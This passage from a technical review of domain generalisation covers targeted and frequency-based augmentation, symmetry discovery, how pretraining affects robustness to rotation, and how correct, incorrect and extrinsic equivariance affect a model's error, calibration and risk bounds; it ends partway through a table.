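The largest gain is on the dataset with only three training domains, far fewer than the theorem requires. Stain colour probably accounts for so much of the difference between hospitals that randomising it helps even when other differences remain.

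To test whether preserving habitat matters, Gao and colleagues also pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, and bird calls onto recordings from any region. Scores fell from 36.5 to 34.7 on iWildCam and from 37.8 to 33.7 on BirdCalls. Without augmentation they were 30.2 and 27.8, so more than half of the improvement on each dataset comes from changing the background regardless of habitat, and the rest comes from preserving the habitat.

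These augmentations require much less knowledge than a formula for $G$, which would describe, for example, how to turn one camera's view into another's. Someone still has to supply the outline of each animal, the colours of the dyes, or the time and pitch range of each bird call, and judge correctly which features are spurious.

### Mixing frequencies instead of consulting an expert

In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to get the same benefit without designing an augmentation for each dataset. Their method, Frequency-Pixel Connect, uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The waves' amplitudes (their strengths) carry much of the image's overall colour and texture, while their phases (their positions) carry most of the information about where edges lie.

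Given images $x_1$ and $x_2$ from different domains, the program partly replaces the amplitudes of $x_1$ with those of $x_2$ and keeps the phases of $x_1$. Call the result $\hat x_f$. It then blends in some of the pixels of $x_2$:

$$\hat x = (1-\lambda_2)\,\hat x_f + \lambda_2\big[(1-\lambda_1)\,x_1 + \lambda_1 x_2\big]$$

The new image keeps the label of $x_1$. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how strongly the pixels of $x_2$ appear in it, and accuracy on the hidden domain depends on tuning them.

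Frequency-Pixel Connect scores 36.3 on iWildCam, slightly below the 36.5 that Gao and colleagues reported for their hand-designed augmentation. It scores 96.3% on Camelyon17 and 38.3 on BirdCalls. On Galaxy10, where the domains are two telescopes, it reaches 62.3% accuracy, compared with 53.2% for the best generic augmentation.

However, the method trains on unlabelled images from the test domain, so its task is domain adaptation, which is easier than the task Gao and colleagues' method faces. On Camelyon17, the same training procedure without the mixing reaches 91.4%. Mixing only pixels lowers this to 69.8%, and mixing only amplitudes raises it to 95.3%. Most of the improvement over earlier scores of about 75% therefore comes from the preliminary training, which includes these unlabelled images.

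Amplitude mixing does not depend on a particular dataset, but it still makes an assumption about how domains differ. It suits changes of stain, lighting or instrument better than changes of geometry. For example, giving an upright 4 the amplitudes of a 4 rotated by 60° does not rotate it, because the strokes' positions depend on its phases, which have not changed.

### Searching for a symmetry

Symmetry discovery aims to recover the rule behind the data, where MUNIT only imitates its appearance. One approach assumes that each transformation has the form

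$$x_t = \exp(tV)\,x$$

This matrix exponential acts on the input, whereas Cai and colleagues apply it to a classifier's weights. The matrix $V$ is unknown, and the number $t$ sets how far the transformation goes. A program starts with a random $V$ and transforms labelled examples by random amounts. It trains a second network to tell the transformed examples from the originals, and adjusts $V$ to make this harder. If the second network does no better than guessing, $V$ is a candidate symmetry.

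If the search finds the $V$ for rotations, the designer again has a formula and can rotate images by any angle, including angles missing from the training data. Perin and Deny's experiments with missing upright digits suggest that ordinary training does not perform such a search by itself.

The test can accept the wrong transformation. Setting $V = 0$ leaves every example unchanged and passes perfectly, so the program also has to reward transformations that move the data. The second network also needs the labels as input. Without them, the test would accept rotation as a symmetry of the linear classifier's points in the plane, even though a half turn reverses every label.

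The test can also reject the right transformation. If 75° is the hidden domain in Rotated MNIST, rotating all the training digits by 15° moves those from the 60° domain to 75°, where there are no original digits, so the second network can identify many of them as transformed. The same rotation would pass on mnist-rot, whose digits cover the full circle. The method therefore works best when the data already cover the whole symmetry, but a designer has the least need to extrapolate in that case.

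The search is also large, because $V$ has 65,536 entries for a 16 × 16 image, and many different matrices could fit 1,000 digits about equally well. A designer can restrict the search to rotations, enlargements, shears and shifts, which take only six numbers to specify. But that restriction is prior knowledge, and it excludes changes in stain or lighting.

### What pretraining contributes

A designer may not need a transformation if a pretrained model has already learned from images like those in the hidden domain. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large model that learns to match images with their captions, and found that targeted augmentation based on expert knowledge added only one or two points. It raised the score on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1% and on iWildCam from 43.5 to 45.5. Even without targeted augmentation, CLIP scored well above the 36.5 that a smaller network reached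 on iWildCam with it.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, ask whether recent progress on benchmarks comes from better methods or from stronger pretraining. They tested methods that start from a version of CLIP on five DomainBed datasets, none of which consists of digits. For each test image, they measured how well the model had matched it to its correct label before any fine-tuning:

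$$\text{alignment} = \frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}$$

Here $f_I(I)$ is the model's representation of the image, and $f_T(T)$ is its representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". Alignment was a much better predictor of accuracy after fine-tuning than whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image.

They then divided the test images at an alignment of 0.21, after removing probable labelling errors and images that contain the label as text. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

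| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood, a recent method | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Model trained on every domain, including the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Some of the drop for CLIP without fine-tuning comes from how Teterwak and colleagues divided the images. CLIP picks the label with the highest alignment, so it does badly on images that align poorly with the correct label. Poorly aligned images are also harder in general, since even the model trained on every domain loses 15 points. But CLIPood loses nearly 28, so fine-tuning on the training domains made up for little of what pretraining had missed.

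Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly rely on pretrained features and learn few new ones that generalise. Better methods still matter, since CLIPood beats ERM by 10 points even on the poorly aligned images. The largest failures are on TerraIncognita, another set of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood scores 19.9%, compared with 83.2% for the model trained on every domain.

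### Objects in unusual poses

Pretraining protects unevenly against rotation. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 three-dimensional objects, both upright and rotated in space. People and AI models chose between two names for each image, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
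|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

Scale alone did not solve the problem for the vision networks. The best of the five was trained on 3.6 billion images, but its accuracy still fell from 100% to 70.1% on the rotated images. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the networks, because Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated images for having fooled another network. On the rest, the five networks averaged 80.0%, while people were almost always right.

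Most of these rotations bring hidden sides of the object into view, as with the photographed cup. Abbas and Deny, whom Ollikka and colleagues cite, found that networks trained with rotated images did well when objects turned within the plane of the image, but not when they turned in depth. Gemini's result shows that pretraining can be enough, but not which part of Gemini's training was responsible.

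These models date from 2024 or earlier. Tests published in 2026 cover newer models but mostly ask them to reason about rotation rather than name rotated objects. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two images and asked whether rotating one could produce the other. The table gives the percentage of true rotated copies that two models from 2025 recognised.

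| Images | Rotation | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90°, 180° or 270° | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Sketches of objects | 90°, 180° or 270° | 84.8 | 73.2 |
| Characters from 50 scripts | 10° to 90° | 70.2 | 55.1 |
| Handwritten English letters | 10° to 90° | 39.1 | 37.0 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on recognising familiar content than on geometry. The gap between photographs and sketches supports this, but the last two rows fit it poorly, because English letters should be more familiar than characters from rare scripts. However, the English test used only 52 letters. The wording of the question also matters, since models did better when asked whether both images showed the same object.

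Judging the size of a rotation is harder still. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that nine open models detected whether an object had rotated with 84.2% accuracy on average. When they had to judge the rotation's size relative to 90°, they scored 37.1%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people scored 93.3%. Proprietary models did better but showed the same pattern. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) similarly finds that nine open models struggle to predict what an image will show after a half turn and to pick the turned version from several candidates.

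A model may therefore recognise an object in two domains even if it cannot determine the rotation between them. This may be enough if the designer needs only the label, but a designer who wants to recover $G$ and use it at a new angle would still have to measure the rotation some other way.

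## When the assumed symmetry is wrong for some labels or inputs

A designer who knows the rotation formula can still build in the wrong symmetry, because the formula does not determine which turns preserve the label. A half turn leaves a 0 looking like a 0, but makes a 6 look like a 9 and turns a 4 into a shape that rarely appears in handwriting. A network invariant to half turns ignores the turn in all three cases. This is an example of *symmetry mismatch*, where the model's symmetry differs from the task's.

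### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, distinguished three relations between a model's symmetry and the true one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, then defined them for individual inputs. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of an input $x$, $f(x)$ its true label and $g$ a transformation in the model's symmetry group. For any input with $p(x) > 0$, exactly one of these cases applies:

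| Case | Condition | Example under a half turn |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $p(gx) > 0$ and $f(gx) = g f(x)$ | 0 |
| Incorrect | $p(gx) > 0$ and $f(gx) \neq g f(x)$ | 6 |
| Extrinsic | $p(gx) = 0$ | 4 |

In digit classification, $g f(x)$ is $f(x)$, because turning an image should not change its label. The case depends on the transformation as well as the digit. If all the digits in a dataset are upright, a 6 is an incorrect case under a half turn but an extrinsic case under a quarter turn, since no digit looks like a 6 on its side.

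### The error that an incorrect symmetry forces

An invariant classifier gives one label to every input in an orbit. If the orbit contains inputs with different true labels, the best choice is the label with the most probability, and all the other inputs are errors. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call the probability of these errors the *total dissent* of the orbit $Gx$:

$$k(Gx) = \min_{y} \int_{Gx} p(z)\, \mathbb{1}\big[f(z) \neq y\big]\, dz$$

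The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the true label of $z$ differs from $y$, and 0 otherwise. Adding up the dissent of all orbits gives a lower bound on the error of any invariant classifier $h$:

$$\mathrm{err}(h) \ge \int_F k(Gx)\, dx$$

where $F$ contains one representative of each orbit.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues illustrate the bound with four inputs and a transformation that swaps $x_0$ with $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $x_3$.

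| Orbit | Probabilities | True labels | Total dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$, $x_1$ | 0.3 and 0.4 | Different | 0.3 |
| $x_2$, $x_3$ | 0.3 together | The same | 0 |

The best invariant classifier gives both $x_0$ and $x_1$ the label of $x_1$, the more probable input, so it gets $x_0$ wrong. Its error is 0.3, and more training data cannot reduce it. A classifier without the invariance constraint could label all four inputs correctly.

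If 6s and 9s look identical after a half turn and each makes up 10% of the data, the bound gives the same 10% minimum error as before. If 6s made up 15% of the data and 9s 5%, the minimum would be 5%, because the classifier could label both digits as 6.

Real 6s and 9s differ enough to reduce this problem. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared a network that is invariant to quarter turns and reflections with an ordinary convolutional network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

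| Digits | Ordinary network | Invariant network | Invariant network, 6s only | Invariant network, 9s only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 96.6 | 92.5 | 63.1 | 76.2 |
| Handwritten (MNIST) | 98.2 | 96.2 | 93.7 | 95.3 |

For printed digits, the bound would limit the invariant network to 90% accuracy if 6s and 9s were exact rotated copies of each other. The network did slightly better, probably because a rotated 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts. Handwritten 6s and 9s are easier to tell apart, but invariance still lowered overall accuracy on MNIST by about two percentage points.

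Part of that loss comes from the reflections, because a vertical flip makes a 2 look like a 5. Accuracy on handwritten 2s fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. A designer who wants only rotations should therefore not choose a group that also contains reflections, even if a software library offers the two together.

The harm also depends on how often the symmetry is wrong. In a robot simulation, Wang, Zhu and colleagues mixed two tasks and used a controller that mirrors its action whenever the scene is mirrored. Mirroring the action is correct for stacking blocks but wrong for sorting them, because the red block must always go to the left. If a share $c$ of the tasks is stacking, the controller can succeed at most $0.5 + 0.5c$ of the time. Its measured success rate closely followed this limit.

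When an invariant model predicts a number, its lowest possible mean squared error is the variance of the true values within each orbit, averaged over the orbits. If two mirror-image inputs are equally likely and have true values of 2 and 6, the best invariant prediction for both is 4, with a mean squared error of 4.

### Small turns add up to a half turn

A designer might try to avoid confusing 6s with 9s by making the classifier invariant only to small turns. This does not work if the requirement applies to every image. Suppose that $f(T_{15}x) = f(x)$ for all images $x$, where $T_{15}$ is a turn of 15°. The turned image $T_{15}x$ is also an image, so turning it by another 15° must leave its label unchanged too. After twelve turns,

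$$f(T_{180}x) = f(T_{165}x) = \dots = f(T_{15}x) = f(x)$$

The classifier is therefore invariant to half turns, although nobody asked for that.

Robey and colleagues' condition avoids the problem because it compares base images only with copies of themselves rotated by up to 75°. The classifier can therefore switch from "6" to "9" somewhere between 75° and 180°, where the benchmark has no 6s.

Small violations of invariance add up in a similar way. If each of the twelve turns changes at most 1% of the answers, a half turn changes at most 12%. Conversely, a classifier that distinguishes every 6 from its half-turned copy must change its answer at least once during the twelve turns, so its average disagreement per turn on 6s is at least 1/12, or about 8%. A penalty on disagreement at all angles would discourage this necessary change, while a penalty restricted to upright images and turns up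 to 75° would not.

Augmentation can rotate images too far in the same way. Suppose a program rotates each training image by a random angle of up to 75° without first undoing its existing rotation. A 6 from the 75° domain can then end up at 150°, where it looks like a 9 rotated 30° in the opposite direction, but the program still labels it a 6.

### What the training data cannot show

Wang, Zhu and colleagues state that these bounds assume training and test inputs have the same distribution. In domain generalisation the distribution changes, so a symmetry that is extrinsic in training can become correct or incorrect at test time.

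Suppose all the training pages are upright. A half turn is then extrinsic for a 4, because no training image shows an upside-down 4. If a new scanner feeds in some pages upside down, upside-down 4s appear with the label 4, and the symmetry becomes correct for them.

An invariance that forces no errors in training can also cause errors in a new domain. Suppose everyone who wrote the training digits gave their 9s a curved tail, so that no half-turned 6 matched a 9. The total dissent in training would be zero, and half-turn invariance would force no errors. But if people in a new country write 9s that look exactly like half-turned 6s, the same invariance could cause a 10% error rate there.

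The designer cannot use the training data to distinguish these possibilities, because the data contain neither the upside-down 4s nor the new 9s. Holding out one training domain at a time does not help if the relevant images are missing from every training domain. The bound for the new domain depends on that domain's distribution, which the designer does not have. The designer therefore has to know from another source that the transformation preserves labels (Premise 2).

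### Invariant labels with unequal orientations

Even if a transformation never changes a label, some orientations may be much more common than others. A coffee mug is still a mug upside down, but photographs usually show it upright. A baseball, by contrast, can appear at any angle. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) studies this condition, called *distributional symmetry breaking*, in which $p(x) \neq p(gx)$ for some input $x$ and transformation $g$.

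Lawrence and colleagues put 6s and 9s in this category, whereas Wang, Zhu and colleagues treat them as incorrect equivariance. The two descriptions fit different assumptions about the images. If a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is identical to a 9, no invariant classifier can label both correctly. If small details still distinguish them, a perfect invariant classifier exists, but it must rely on those details because it cannot use orientation.

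Lawrence and colleagues measure how unequal the orientations are by testing whether a second classifier can detect random rotations:

1. Divide the dataset into two halves at random, ignoring the labels.
2. Rotate each example in one half by a random member of the group.
3. Train a classifier to tell the rotated half from the original half.
4. Measure its accuracy on new examples prepared in the same way.

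An accuracy of 0.5 means that the classifier can only guess, as it would if all orientations were equally common. An accuracy near 1 means that the original examples have recognisable preferred orientations. For a finite group with $|G|$ members, the highest possible accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2|G|}$$

With quarter turns, this is 87.5%, because a quarter of the "rotated" images are turned by 0°. These images, an eighth of all the examples, are indistinguishable from the originals.

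MNIST scores 86.9% for quarter turns, almost the maximum. The scores for three-dimensional rotations are 93.9% on ModelNet40, a set of computer models of everyday objects, and 89.7% and 98.3% on the molecule datasets QM7b and QM9. Most researchers use a version of ModelNet40 that is already aligned. Lawrence and colleagues trace QM9's preferred orientations to the program that generated its molecular structures, which can align molecules by default.

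OC20, which contains molecules on catalyst surfaces, is also strongly aligned, probably because its surfaces lie in a fixed plane. In rMD17, a set of molecular simulations, alignment varies widely between molecules. The test also works for symmetries other than rotation. In a dataset that describes crystals as text, the order of the atoms should make no difference, but a classifier distinguished shuffled atom lists from the originals with 95% accuracy.

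### When orientation helps to predict the label

A high score on this test does not show whether rotation invariance will help. Lawrence and colleagues trained networks with and without random rotations, then tested them on examples in their original orientations and in random ones. The table gives percentage accuracy for ModelNet40 and MNIST. For QM9, it gives the average error in predicting a molecule's dipole moment, in debyes, so lower is better.

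| Training | Test orientations | ModelNet40 | MNIST | QM9 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rotations | Original | 78.1 | 98.8 | 0.275 |
| With rotations | Original | 62.0 | 97.6 | 0.245 |
| Without rotations | Random | 16.9 | 40.7 | 0.471 |
| With rotations | Random | 62.4 | 97.6 | 0.243 |

On examples in their original orientations, augmentation lowered accuracy on ModelNet40 by 16 points but slightly improved predictions on QM9. An equivariant network reduced the QM9 error much further, to 0.131, although QM9 molecules are even more strongly aligned than ModelNet40 objects.

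To find out why, Lawrence and colleagues tried to predict the answer from an example's orientation alone. On ModelNet40, this gave 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, so orientation contains some information about the type of object. On QM9, random rotation increased the error by only 2% to 5%, depending on the property.

The difference of 3.6 points on ModelNet40 is much smaller than the 16-point drop from augmentation. Orientation may also help indirectly. For example, if every chair stands upright, a network can detect the seat at a particular height. Predicting from orientation alone would not measure this benefit.

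Lawrence and colleagues suggest that symmetry helps on QM9 because small groups of atoms point in many directions, even though whole molecules are aligned. The rotation test's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 65.9% when they applied it to these small groups. An equivariant network can recognise the same group of atoms in any direction without learning each direction separately. However, they have not shown that this causes the improvement.

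### Correlated features in regression

Linear regression shows how invariance can do harm even when the true relation is invariant. Lawrence and colleagues consider $d$ input features, of which only $d_0$ are invariant, and a target that depends only on the invariant ones. There are $n$ training examples, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. If $n > d + 1$, the expected errors above the unavoidable noise are:

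| Method | Expected excess error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$ |
| Training with full augmentation | $\sigma^2 d_0/(n-d_0-1)$ |
| Averaging the trained predictor over the group | $\sigma^2\, \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_{\mathrm{inv}})/(n-d-1)$ |

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{inv}}$ keeps only the part that concerns invariant features. Augmentation always helps in this setting, but averaging after training can do harm.

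For example, suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and the transformation reverses the sign of only the second. The trace is then $1/(1-\rho^2)$. With 23 examples and a correlation of 0.9, the excess error is $0.10\,\sigma^2$ for ordinary least squares, $0.05\,\sigma^2$ with augmentation and $0.26\,\sigma^2$ with averaging. Because the features are so similar, least squares estimates their individual weights unreliably. If the first weight is too large and the second too small, the two errors mostly cancel. Averaging removes the second feature, so the error from the first weight remains.

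Elesedy and Zaidi's proof that averaging helps requires transformed inputs to be as common as the originals. It does not apply here because reversing the second feature would change the correlation from 0.9 to −0.9.

Augmentation itself can do harm when there are more features than examples, as in many neural networks. Lawrence and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which each of a small number of invariant features is almost perfectly correlated with a non-invariant one. Ordinary regression can use both features in each pair, but augmentation makes the non-invariant one useless.

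### Useful in one domain, misleading in another

The ModelNet40 results also show the danger of relying on orientation. The network trained without rotations was 16 points better than the one trained with them on the original orientations, but about 45 points worse on random ones. It would be the better choice only if fewer than about 26% of the objects in use were randomly oriented. For MNIST, the threshold is about 2%, because augmentation lowers accuracy on upright digits so little.

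Whether orientation remains useful in a new domain depends on what determines it. Gravity keeps most mugs upright in every kitchen, so a classifier can reasonably rely on their orientation in a new kitchen. A molecule's orientation in a file may depend only on the program that wrote the file, and another laboratory's program may follow a different convention. Test examples from the original source would not reveal this problem, because they follow the same convention as the training data.

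### When extrinsic symmetry helps

Extrinsic symmetry doesn't force a model to make errors on the original distribution, and it can make learning easier. Wang, Park and colleagues tested this with pairs of images of three toy ducks. In the second image, the ducks had turned together by a multiple of 45°, and the network had to identify the angle. When the camera is directly overhead, turning the ducks has the same effect as turning the image. With a tilted camera the effects differ, because turning the image produces a view that the camera never records.

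A network with built-in image rotations still did better than an ordinary network when the camera was tilted, especially with little training data. The same was true for the other extrinsic changes to the images. Augmenting the ordinary network's training data with rotated images nearly closed the gap. An imprecise symmetry may therefore help a network learn the true one.

Wang, Park and colleagues then made the symmetry incorrect by reversing the sign of the angle whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Turning the whole scene can change which duck is on the left, so half of each orbit has the reversed label. Reversal makes no difference to two of the eight angles, 0° and 180°, but an invariant network can be right only half the time on the other six. Its highest possible accuracy is

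$$\tfrac{2}{8} \times 1 + \tfrac{6}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 62.5\%$$

The ordinary network did better in this case.

Experiments with simulated robots gave similar results. With a fixed, tilted camera, equivariant controllers outperformed the alternatives on five tasks, such as picking up blocks and opening drawers. Their performance fell as the camera moved further from an overhead view, especially when it was lowered from 30° to 15° above the horizontal. When the simulator randomly mirrored the camera image without mirroring the correct action, the equivariant controller barely learned, while an ordinary one still learned a useful policy.

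### When extrinsic symmetry harms

Extrinsic symmetry can also hide an easy clue. Wang, Zhu and colleagues give an example with four points in three dimensions, which could have these coordinates:

| Class | Points |
|---|---|
| Positive | $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 1)$ |
| Negative | $(0, 1, -1)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$ |

The sign of the third coordinate gives the class, so a linear classifier can label all four points correctly. Requiring the classifier to be invariant when that sign changes imposes an extrinsic symmetry, because changing the sign never turns one of the four points into another. The linear classifier can then use only the first two coordinates, and no straight line separates the classes in that plane, so it can get at most three of the four points right. A more flexible classifier could still separate them, but only with a more complicated rule.

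In a related robot experiment, the left and right sides of the workspace were different shades of grey. Mirrored scenes therefore never occurred in the data, which made mirror symmetry extrinsic. The robot had to push one block to the left and another to the right. An ordinary controller succeeded 99.5% of the time and a mirror-equivariant one 71.5%, because the equivariant controller had to learn the pattern of greys to tell left from right.

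In both examples, the symmetry removes the difference that most easily determines the answer. In the duck experiment, the camera's tilt gave no information about how far the ducks had turned, so ignoring it lost little. Some methods soften or limit the symmetry. For example, the networks in *Aligning Network Equivariance with Data Symmetry* (2026) adapt it to each image.

### Confidence under the wrong symmetry

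Symmetry mismatch can also make a network's confidence misleading. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. A classifier that is always 90% confident but right only 70% of the time has a calibration error of 20%.

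One experiment used artificial data in which the assumed symmetry was correct for only some points. When it was correct for a small share of them, an invariant network's accuracy was below about 70% and its calibration error reached about 25%. An ordinary network's calibration changed little as that share varied.

Berman and colleagues classified images of galaxies using networks with rotational symmetry built in. This symmetry is correct for the task because a galaxy's type does not depend on its orientation. Accuracy generally rose with the number of rotations built into the network, but calibration error followed no consistent trend.

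A classifier with an incorrect symmetry can still be well calibrated. If 6s and 9s were identical after a half turn and equally common, an invariant classifier could label them all "6" with 50% confidence and be right half the time. But in a new domain with three times as many 9s as 6s, it would be right only 25% of the time at the same confidence. Berman and colleagues' theorems do not cover this change because they assume that training and test data have the same distribution.

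Building in the wrong symmetry can also make a network overestimate the noise in the data. Berman and colleagues trained networks to predict a pattern of arrows in space and the amount of random variation in each arrow. The pattern had no randomness, but it lacked the symmetry built into one of the networks. That network predicted arrows of almost zero length and very high noise. Someone relying on its noise estimates might conclude that no model could do better, even though removing the built-in symmetry would solve the problem.

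## When the transformation is only roughly right

A designer can be right that rotation leaves every label unchanged and still have the rotation slightly wrong. The camera may have been at 80° but logged at 75°, or the new images may be smaller as well as rotated. Premise 2 then holds, but Premise 1 holds only approximately, because the assumed map $\hat G(x, e)$ differs from the true map $G(x, e)$. The damage depends on the kind of error and how the method uses the map.

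### Value, range, missing cause and family

With a *wrong parameter value*, the designer has the right formula but the wrong number, such as 70° for a domain at 75°. A classifier that is invariant over a range containing both angles is unaffected because it doesn't use the number. A method that turns each image back before classifying it leaves the digit tilted by 5°, as ordinary handwriting often is. A parameter-dependent classifier is more sensitive to the error. In the plane example, using the weights for 70° at 75° mislabels about 3% of the points.

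An error that all domains share is often harmless. If every recorded angle is 5° too high, the differences between domains are still correct. Using the wrong unit is harmless only for some methods. A rotation formula that expects degrees but receives radians turns every image by the wrong amount, while a method that learns how weights change with the recorded angle can work in either unit.

A *wrong range* is an interval that either excludes the test value or is wider than necessary. A classifier trained to be invariant to rotations up to 60° has no guarantee between 60° and 75°. An interval that is too wide mostly covers images that never occur, which is the extrinsic case of Wang, Zhu and colleagues. Too wide an interval can hide a useful clue, but it is usually the safer mistake unless it includes rotations that change a label.

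A *missing source of variation* is a second change that the designer did not know about. Suppose the images at 75° are also 10% smaller. A point that should be 10 pixels from the centre is then only 9 pixels from it. This 1-pixel error is about as large as a 6° mistake in the angle would cause, but no choice of angle can correct it, because rotation preserves distances from the centre.

With a *wrong family of maps*, the formula itself is unsuitable. For example, the designer may assume a 15° rotation when the digits have a 15° italic slant, which slides each row sideways in proportion to its height. The two maps agree to within 0.4 pixels for a point 10 pixels above the centre. But a point 10 pixels to the side of the centre moves 2.6 pixels under the rotation and stays fixed under the slant. Over all points 10 pixels from the centre, the assumed rotation has a root-mean-square error of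 1.9 pixels, the same as making no correction. The best rotation, about 7.6°, still has an error of 1.3 pixels.

### A bound on the misstated risk

The *risk* of a classifier $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss there. A designer who uses $\hat G$ to estimate it computes the second of these quantities instead of the first:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(G(X,e)), Y\big), \qquad \hat R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(\hat G(X,e)), Y\big)$$

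Suppose that the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, whatever the label:

$$\big|\ell(f(x), y) - \ell(f(x'), y)\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Applying this to each pair of images $G(X,e)$ and $\hat G(X,e)$, then averaging, gives

$$\big|R_e(f) - \hat R_e(f)\big| \le L\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|G(X,e) - \hat G(X,e)\big\|$$

If $L$ is 0.1 and the true and assumed images are on average 2 units apart, the estimated risk is wrong by at most 0.2, so an estimate of 0.3 means the true risk is between 0.1 and 0.5. The bound covers all four kinds of error because it depends only on how far apart the two images are.

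If the rotation angle is wrong by $\delta$, a point $r$ pixels from the centre lands $2r\sin(\delta/2)$ pixels from its correct position. At 10 pixels from the centre, this is about 0.9 pixels for a 5° error and 2.6 pixels for a 15° error.

The distance in the bound is between lists of pixel values, so it differs from these displacements. Suppose one row of an image contains a white stroke two pixels wide on a black background, with white as 1 and black as 0. Shifting the stroke by 0.9 pixels changes one pixel from 1 to 0.1 and another from 0 to 0.9, a distance of about 1.27. Shifting it by two pixels gives a distance of 2, because the old and new strokes no longer overlap. Shifting it by five pixels also gives 2. Pixel distance therefore rises steeply for small errors in the angle, then differs little between moderate and large ones.

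### Why the bound says little about deep networks

For deep networks, the bound is often too loose to use. If a stroke 20 rows tall shifts by 0.9 pixels in every row, the distance between the two images is $\sqrt{20 \times 1.62}$, or about 5.7. With $L = 1$, the bound on the change in cross-entropy loss is also 5.7, although a classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of only 2.3.

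The $L$ that a designer can prove is usually far above 1. The standard method multiplies the limits for each layer, so ten layers that can each double a distance give a factor of 1,024. Some networks have no finite limit. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021) note this in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* about their own network, which has layers that multiply features together.

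Even the smallest valid $L$ has to cover the worst possible change to an image, such as tiny pixel changes designed to fool the network. A 5° rotation error is much more ordinary, and a network trained on slanted handwriting may hardly respond to it.

If the designer trusts the formula and knows the angle to within 5°, a better check is to rotate labelled test digits to a series of angles from 70° to 80° and record the highest risk. The true risk cannot exceed this value, apart from sampling error and gaps between the tested angles. The same check works for a suspected change of size if the designer varies size and angle together, but it doesn't cover changes that nobody has thought of.

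### Tolerance in the invariance constraint

Robey and colleagues introduced the margin of disagreement $\gamma$ to make their constraint easier to enforce, but it can also allow for some error in the map. Suppose the best classifier is exactly invariant under the true map, but its predictions differ by 0.02 under the assumed one. A strict constraint with the assumed map would exclude this classifier, while a margin of 0.025 would admit it.

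The multiplier in their training method, which is the weight on a constraint, can help reveal a bad map. Under strong duality, the total multiplier at the optimum measures how fast the lowest achievable loss falls as the margin grows. With a total multiplier of 2, raising the margin from 0.025 to 0.035 would lower that loss by about 0.02. A multiplier that stays high means the constraint conflicts with fitting the labels. A wrong map could cause this conflict, but so could a network that is too small.

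The margin limits only the size of the disagreement, so it also allows classifiers whose disagreement is unrelated to the error in the map. It is therefore useful only when the assumed map is nearly right.

### An equivariant network with a free path beside it

Finzi and colleagues build the assumed symmetry into each layer but add an ordinary layer alongside it. The layer's weight matrix is a sum $W = A + B$, where $A$ must be equivariant and $B$ can be any matrix. Training adds a penalty of

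$$\frac{\|A\|^2}{2\sigma_a^2} + \frac{\|B\|^2}{2\sigma_b^2}$$

If $\sigma_a$ is much larger than $\sigma_b$, the prior penalises weights in $B$ much more than weights in $A$, so the network uses $B$ mainly for what $A$ cannot fit. This is called a *residual pathway prior*.

Suppose a reflection swaps two pixels, so an invariant linear predictor must give them equal weights. If fitting the data takes weights of 3 and 1, $A$ can contribute 2 and 2, and $B$ can contribute +1 and −1. With $\sigma_a^2 = 10^5$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 1$, the values Finzi and colleagues use in their main comparison, the penalty is 0.00004 for $A$ and 1 for $B$.

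*Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) describes $\sigma_b$ as substantially smaller than $\sigma_a$. Finzi and colleagues point out that the prior favours symmetric weights even when $\sigma_b$ is larger, because both paths can produce symmetric weights and only $B$ can produce non-symmetric ones.

The idea was tested on two physics problems, predicting the inertia of a set of masses and the motion of a double pendulum. Each problem had three versions.

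| Assumed symmetry | Example | Result for the residual pathway network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Pendulum without wind | About as good as the strictly equivariant network |
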